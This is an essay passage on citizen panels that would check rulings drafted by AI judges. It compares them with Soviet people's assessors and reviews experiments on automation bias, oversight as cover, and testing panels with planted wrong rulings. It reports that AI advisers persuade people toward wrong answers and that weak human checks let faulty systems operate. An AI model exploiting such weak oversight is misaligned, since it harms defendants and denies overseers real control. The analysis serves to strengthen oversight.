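*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) studied a decision in which people approve a proposal they did not work out themselves. In the study, 572 members of a German-language volunteer panel read about how the European Union's annual budget is distributed. One group read that EU politicians decided it, as they do now. Another read that an AI system decided it alone, and a third read that the system proposed a budget and politicians then passed it. All three groups saw the same budget.

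Respondents trusted the AI system least when it acted alone. It scored 0.35 points lower than the politicians for both the fairness of the process and acceptance of the decision, on scales based on five-point answers. When politicians passed the system's proposal, neither rating differed significantly from that for politicians alone. Respondents still noticed the loss of democratic input, rating citizens' opportunity to take part 0.26 points lower than for politicians alone.

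Respondents saw the mixed arrangement as largely automated, rating it 4.16 on a five-point scale, against 4.52 for the AI system alone and 2.11 for politicians alone. They still accepted its decisions as readily as those of politicians. Human approval that might have been a formality was apparently enough, which is the best support in these experiments for the idea that a facade can work. However, the text respondents read did not say whether the politicians ever rejected a proposal, and respondents may have assumed that they could and sometimes did. If it had said that the politicians passed every budget unchanged, they would have looked more like nodders. The experiment also concerned elected professionals, so it does not show that two laymen would have had the same effect.

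*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, similarly found more support for AI where people think it adds to human abilities than where they think it replaces human judgement. Only 12.4 per cent of these studies, about 31, were survey experiments. Nearly 60 per cent were ordinary surveys, which are worse at separating the effect of the procedure from people's other feelings about a technology.

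People seem to care about being heard even when the judge is a machine. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which lay people thought human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. People may therefore value human courts partly for their procedure, which does not require assessors.

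### Minutes and decades

These experiments measure how strangers react to a short description. Pan's participants spent about 15 minutes on the survey and had the descriptions of the four bodies in mind for only a few of those minutes. Starke and Lünich's respondents knew that the AI arrangements were hypothetical. Participants could tick "I accept the decision" without going to prison, paying maintenance or giving up anything else. Accepting a court ruling means paying the fine, not appealing, and perhaps not complaining to the neighbours, and none of the experiments observed this behaviour.

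Vignette experiments also introduce an arrangement that participants have barely encountered, whereas the Soviet public lived with assessors for more than seventy years. Political scientists distinguish approval of a particular decision from longer-lasting goodwill towards the institution. James Gibson, a scholar of public attitudes to courts, treats this goodwill as a reservoir that helps people tolerate rulings they dislike. Pan and colleagues mention the US Supreme Court's decision of the disputed 2000 presidential election. Many Americans thought it wrong, but officials and the public complied quickly and the Court's standing did not fall measurably. Goodwill towards a court builds up over years, so reading a single vignette cannot show whether a lay bench adds to it.

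A study participant who reads once that a jury decided a case has no reason to doubt it, but over a lifetime people hear about many cases and can learn whether lay members ever affect the outcome. An arrangement that raises acceptance in an experiment could therefore lower it after twenty years, once people have learned that the lay members make little difference. Acceptance could also grow with time, because a familiar arrangement may come to seem natural even to people who joke about it, and they might miss it if it were abolished.

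Researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up with different kinds of courts. They could compare trust before and after a country abolished its assessors, but Russia changed its procedural codes, its appeals and much of its political life in the same years. In Mazepus's study, being heard affected Russian and Ukrainian students in the same direction as Dutch and French students, which counts against the idea that Soviet rule left people indifferent to consultation. But the students answered about two decades after Soviet rule ended, and the questions were about a government commission, not a court.

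Soviet citizens had better sources on assessors than any vignette. Hundreds of thousands of people served at any one time, and their families and workmates could ask them what went on in the deliberation room. The law kept deliberations secret, but an assessor could tell his family whether anyone had wanted his opinion without revealing the details of a case.

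## Citizen panels attached to AI judges

If a court let an AI system write its rulings and gave a panel of citizens the power to vote them down, the panellists would be in much the same position as people's assessors, who voted beside a professional judge with far more legal knowledge. By analogy, Soviet, Polish and Chinese experience suggests where a citizen panel could fail. It does not show that one would, because an AI system differs from a professional judge in ways that could help the panel as well as weaken it.

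### What courts use AI for, and who signs

For now, judges and clerks check AI output in court. The fullest European count of digital court tools is in the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice. It lists 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Of the new tools, 33 support decisions, for example by summarising documents or calculating compensation. CEPEJ had heard of no fully automated decisions without human supervision. It also had no evidence that AI makes justice fairer or rulings more accurate, and it notes that countries have no systematic way of measuring the effects.

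Human supervision of court software can take different forms. In a Taiwanese pilot, software drafted complete rulings in drink-driving and some fraud cases, including the facts, the reasoning and the verdict, and the judge could issue them unchanged. In a Frankfurt court's test on air passengers' claims, the judge ruled first and then assembled the text from passages the software had prepared. News Arena India, which describes both, adds that clerks in Estonia oversee a semi-automated procedure for money claims of up to €7,000. The Taiwanese judge, unlike the Frankfurt one, saw the software's verdict before deciding and would need reasons to reject it.

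Morocco openly uses AI to draft preliminary judgments in labour and traffic cases, according to AI Counsel's *oyez oyez ai*. The same source reports a 2025 survey in which 17 per cent of US state courts were using generative AI. Some American judges use it to prepare for hearings. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, has an AI tool turn the parties' filings into a timeline, which used to take his clerks up to an hour (Wu 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*).

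Official rules mostly require a human to make the decision. Under Council of Europe guidelines, the output of generative AI never binds a court, and people must always have access to a human judge. ThePrint's *AI in courts* reports that India's Supreme Court has published draft rules confining AI to an "assistive capacity". Australia and New Zealand bar generative AI from drafting judgments, while Chinese judges regularly use AI for research and drafting, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Navigating AI in the Courts*. Chinese judges also sit with assessors, so a few assessors have probably already voted on a ruling that AI helped to write.

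### The Soviet bench and an AI bench

A court with an AI judge could copy the Soviet arrangement almost exactly or differ from it in every respect. The last two columns of the table show hypothetical courts at these two extremes.

| Question | Soviet people's court | AI court that repeats it | AI court that guards against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the panel? | Workplace meetings, with officials setting the numbers and approving the lists | The ministry that runs the system | A separate body, by a new random draw for each case |
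| Who prepares the file? | The investigator | The AI system, as a summary | The parties, with the AI system adding an index |
| Who explains the law? | The judge whom the assessors would have to outvote | The AI system that wrote the ruling | A lawyer with no vote |
| What happens on disagreement? | The majority wins, but a dissent sends the file to a senior official | The ruling stands unless the panel is unanimous | The case goes to a human judge |
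| Who can reverse the result? | A higher court without lay members | The operator of the system | Human judges, who review approvals as well as rejections |
| What does the court publish? | The judgment, without any dissents | The ruling, with a note that citizens approved it | The ruling, the votes and the panel's reasons |

An AI system could help panellists most with the case file. Only about 36 of Zarovneva's 480 assessors had read a whole file. Software could give every panellist the complete record in plain language, with each statement linked to its source page. But a panellist who knows the case only from the system's summary cannot tell what the summary left out. Judge Rodriguez has the filings, and lawyers on both sides who will object if his timeline is wrong. A panel with neither would depend on the AI more than a Soviet assessor depended on the judge, since the assessor had at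 least sat through the trial.

A record of every vote would be just as useful. Soviet archives hold only the disagreements that somebody wrote down, and most outvoted Polish judges wrote nothing. A court that logged each panellist's opinion before and after the discussion could count how many changed their minds and in which direction. But the operator could also use the log to see who had voted against the system. The Shaanxi court stopped telephoning assessors it found a nuisance, and an operator could do the same unless somebody else drew the panel.

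An AI judge has no career to protect and no superior to criticise it for too many suspended sentences, so it lacks the Polish judge's motive for pressing the assessors to agree. But court staff could still put pressure on panels. If officials are judged on how many cases the court closes, each panel that rejects a ruling slows them down, and they might start giving panels only ten minutes a case, much as overworked Chinese courts skipped deliberation.

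### Who would stand where the party stood

Party committees influenced Soviet verdicts mainly by deciding who became a judge. In an AI court, the equivalent power would belong to whoever chooses the system, selects the rulings it learns from, writes its instructions and approves its updates. That might be a justice ministry, a court administration, a private supplier or a group of senior judges. CEPEJ describes a Bulgarian tool that drafts judicial acts from binding case law and from rulings selected by appellate and cassation judges. This is a reasonable way to keep the law consistent, but it also lets senior judges shape the draft before a case is brought, and a panel that saw only the draft would not know which rulings they had left out.

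The operator of an AI judge may have no interest in any particular verdict. A supplier wants its contract renewed, and a ministry wants shorter queues. In criminal cases, however, the state is also a party, and a state that runs both the judge and the prosecution has an obvious reason to tolerate errors in its own favour. Even an honest operator could build an old bias into the system. Russian judges acquit so rarely that a system that convicted everyone would match more than 99.5 per cent of their verdicts and appear extremely accurate.

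An official's telephone call to a Soviet judge affected one case, whereas a change to an AI system's instructions would affect every case of that kind on the same day, with no judge to persuade or to complain afterwards. But a court could publish each version of the instructions. If the operator gave them access, outsiders could also run the same thousand cases through the system before and after a change and compare the verdicts. Nobody could do that with a Soviet judge, which is why historians still argue over guesses about the influence of officials' calls.

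### How often people correct a machine

A panel protects defendants only if its members notice wrong rulings, and recent experiments on whether people notice an AI's mistakes have had conflicting results. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave had an AI give some participants faulty answers to reasoning problems. In one experiment with 359 people, those who used the AI followed it 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong, as Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds* reports that in a later experiment, a small bonus and immediate feedback on each answer raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent, which means participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

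People who had already formed an opinion were much more stubborn. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and lay people's judgements of whether videos were fake. When the AI wrongly contradicted people, they kept their original answer 80 per cent of the time. When it correctly contradicted them, they switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time. They resisted wrong advice more because they were attached to their own view than because they could tell good advice from bad.

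Deciding first does not always protect people, though, especially if they then talk to the machine. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. An AI adviser that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier conversation still persuaded people 48 per cent of the time when they were not told the correct answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figure fell to 21 per cent. Talking with the AI was considerably more persuasive than simply being shown its answer. In a separate comparison, people relied on AI advisers more than on human ones, by 83 to 65 per cent.

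Citizens on a panel would rarely get the feedback that mattered in these experiments. Appeals take months, so a panellist who served for a fortnight would have gone home before the result, and many wrong rulings never come to light. An AI system that answered the panel's legal questions in conversation could also be more persuasive than a written explanation, whether or not it was right. This is a reason to have a lawyer who had no part in the ruling do the explaining.

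The hardest cases are a particular worry because they are where a court would most want a human check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test items on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. One way of showing people the AI's output raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance, and seeing the output led people to adopt wrong answers more often than not. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice also made people less willing to admit ignorance. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong with a mostly reliable one. Soviet law forbade assessors to abstain, but a citizen panel should probably be able to report that it cannot tell.

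The most encouraging experiment is based on a real court task. When a debtor in Los Angeles does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff spend about four minutes checking each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to check these requests and gave some of them an AI system's recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations from the file. The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few that students working alone would have avoided.

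The software in that experiment found passages in the file, checked that they occurred there, and then wrote its explanation, so a student could quickly verify a date or a sum. A panel could check a limitation period the same way. The software would help the panel less in deciding whether a witness had lied, because no highlighted passage can settle that.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several measures against automatic approval that would suit a panel. People should record their own judgement before they see the machine's, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and suffer no career penalty for an override. The Soviet rule that the judge spoke last was also meant to let assessors form their own judgement first, but it is easier for a court to hide an AI's draft until everyone has voted than it was for a judge to hide an opinion.

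Berger and colleagues tested a stricter form of independence, in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. In 100 typical cases, the two disagree in about 34. People who receive the AI's advice reach the right answer in about 17 or 18 of these, and tie-breakers in 21. Tie-breakers do better because they more often side with the AI when it is right. But they reject its wrong answers only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who receive its advice and disagree. People tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI. A court might choose the tie-breaker to get the most accurate rulings overall, but would have reason to hesitate if it wanted citizens to catch the AI's errors.

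### Oversight as cover

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks a weak human check can be worse than none. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can reliably do what any of these policies call for. He argues that the policies therefore provide cover for faulty algorithms by letting agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

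In Green's account, the human overseer also takes the blame. After the Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. The operator of an AI court could blame the panel, as Polish judges could blame the assessors, but here the excuse would protect the more powerful side, the operator, from the public. It might well work, since respondents in Starke and Lünich's experiment readily accepted a budget drawn up by an AI once politicians had passed it.

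In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing. It upheld the sentence before it partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory. He argues that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that if a score may change sentences, the judge's discretion does not remove the risk. He similarly argues that an algorithm that needs many overrides should not be in use.

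This is too strict for an AI judge that is good but imperfect. If the system issued 100,000 rulings a year and 2 per cent were wrong, a panel that caught half of the errors would spare 1,000 people a wrong ruling. Green's argument still has force because panels also make mistakes. If the panel also rejected 1 per cent of the 98,000 correct rulings, it would undo 980 good decisions, nearly cancelling the benefit. Sending rejected rulings to a human judge would keep most of the benefit but would require 1,980 extra hearings.

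Evidence from real courts only partly supports Green. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores, mostly in American criminal courts. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the score's recommendation 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Other studies report frequent overrides, and one found that the scores' influence declined over time. The review therefore finds no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. However, these judges were experienced professionals with firm opinions, looking at a simple score. Citizens reading a finished ruling with reasons are more like the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The trial is also consistent with Green's main point, since the overrides did not measurably improve the decisions.

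Some overrides do help. In a study of 62 judges that the review describes, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details missing from its data. An assessor who knows how a particular factory works could conceivably do the same.

Green proposes that an agency justify its choice of algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and that the public review and approve the plan before the agency may use the system. He also distinguishes oversight of single decisions from people's councils that govern algorithms as a whole. A citizen body that controlled the AI judge's instructions and updates would have power closer to what party committees held over Soviet judges, and it would not have to find every error one ruling at a time. But if officials decided what it could vote on, it would be vulnerable to the same methods as the workplace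 meetings.

### Testing a panel with wrong rulings

Agreement with an AI judge proves little about a panel, just as agreement with the judge proved little about the assessors, because a careful panel also agrees with an accurate judge. Some of the guidance that Green reviews treats frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is overseeing the algorithm. Suppose the AI is right in 98 per cent of cases, and a careful panel catches four in five of its errors and never rejects a correct ruling. The panel will disagree in only 1.6 per cent of cases and has about a 20 per cent chance of approving 100 rulings in a row (0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20). A panel that read nothing would also approve all 100.

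A court could learn much more by inserting rulings it knows to be wrong. Lawyers independent of the operator would take closed cases with an established result and rewrite each ruling to include a serious error, such as an expired limitation period or a misquoted witness. The court would mix these with ordinary rulings, without telling the panels which were which, and count how many of the wrong ones they rejected. Since the cases are closed, a missed error would harm nobody. The careful panel that had a 20 per cent chance of looking like a rubber stamp over 100 ordinary rulings would have practically no chance of missing 20 wrong ones in a row (0.2²⁰).

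If a panel catches none of the 20 inserted rulings, its true catch rate is probably below 14 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, but it need not be zero. The limit is the catch rate *p* at which the chance of missing all 20, (1 − *p*)²⁰, is 5 per cent. With 10 inserted rulings the limit would be 26 per cent, and with 60 it would be 5 per cent. The estimate is less precise when a panel catches about half, since one that caught 10 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere between about 27 and 73 per cent.

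A Los Angeles court unintentionally ran a version of this test, with human staff and no AI. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough to rule one out, but the court had rejected none of the 92. By the same formula, six misses in a row put the upper limit on the catch rate at 39 per cent, so six cases prove little. But law students without AI, who had a checklist and up to ten minutes a case, rejected eight of the 11 seriously defective files they saw. The students' files were not the same as the court's, and they rejected more sound ones than the court did. Still, the difference suggests that a panel's catch rate may depend on its time and instructions as much as on its members' character.

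A fair test would also count the correct rulings that panels rejected, because a panel that rejected everything would catch every error. The inserted errors would have to be about as hard to spot as the AI's real ones, but an operator who chose them would be tempted to choose easy ones. Telling panellists afterwards which errors they missed would give them the feedback that helped participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

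The test can measure only errors that lawyers already recognise. Many Polish assessors thought the usual sentences for some thefts were too severe. A panel that shared this view would lose marks for rejecting rulings that lawyers consider correct, even though courts had lay members partly to bring a different sense of justice to the bench.
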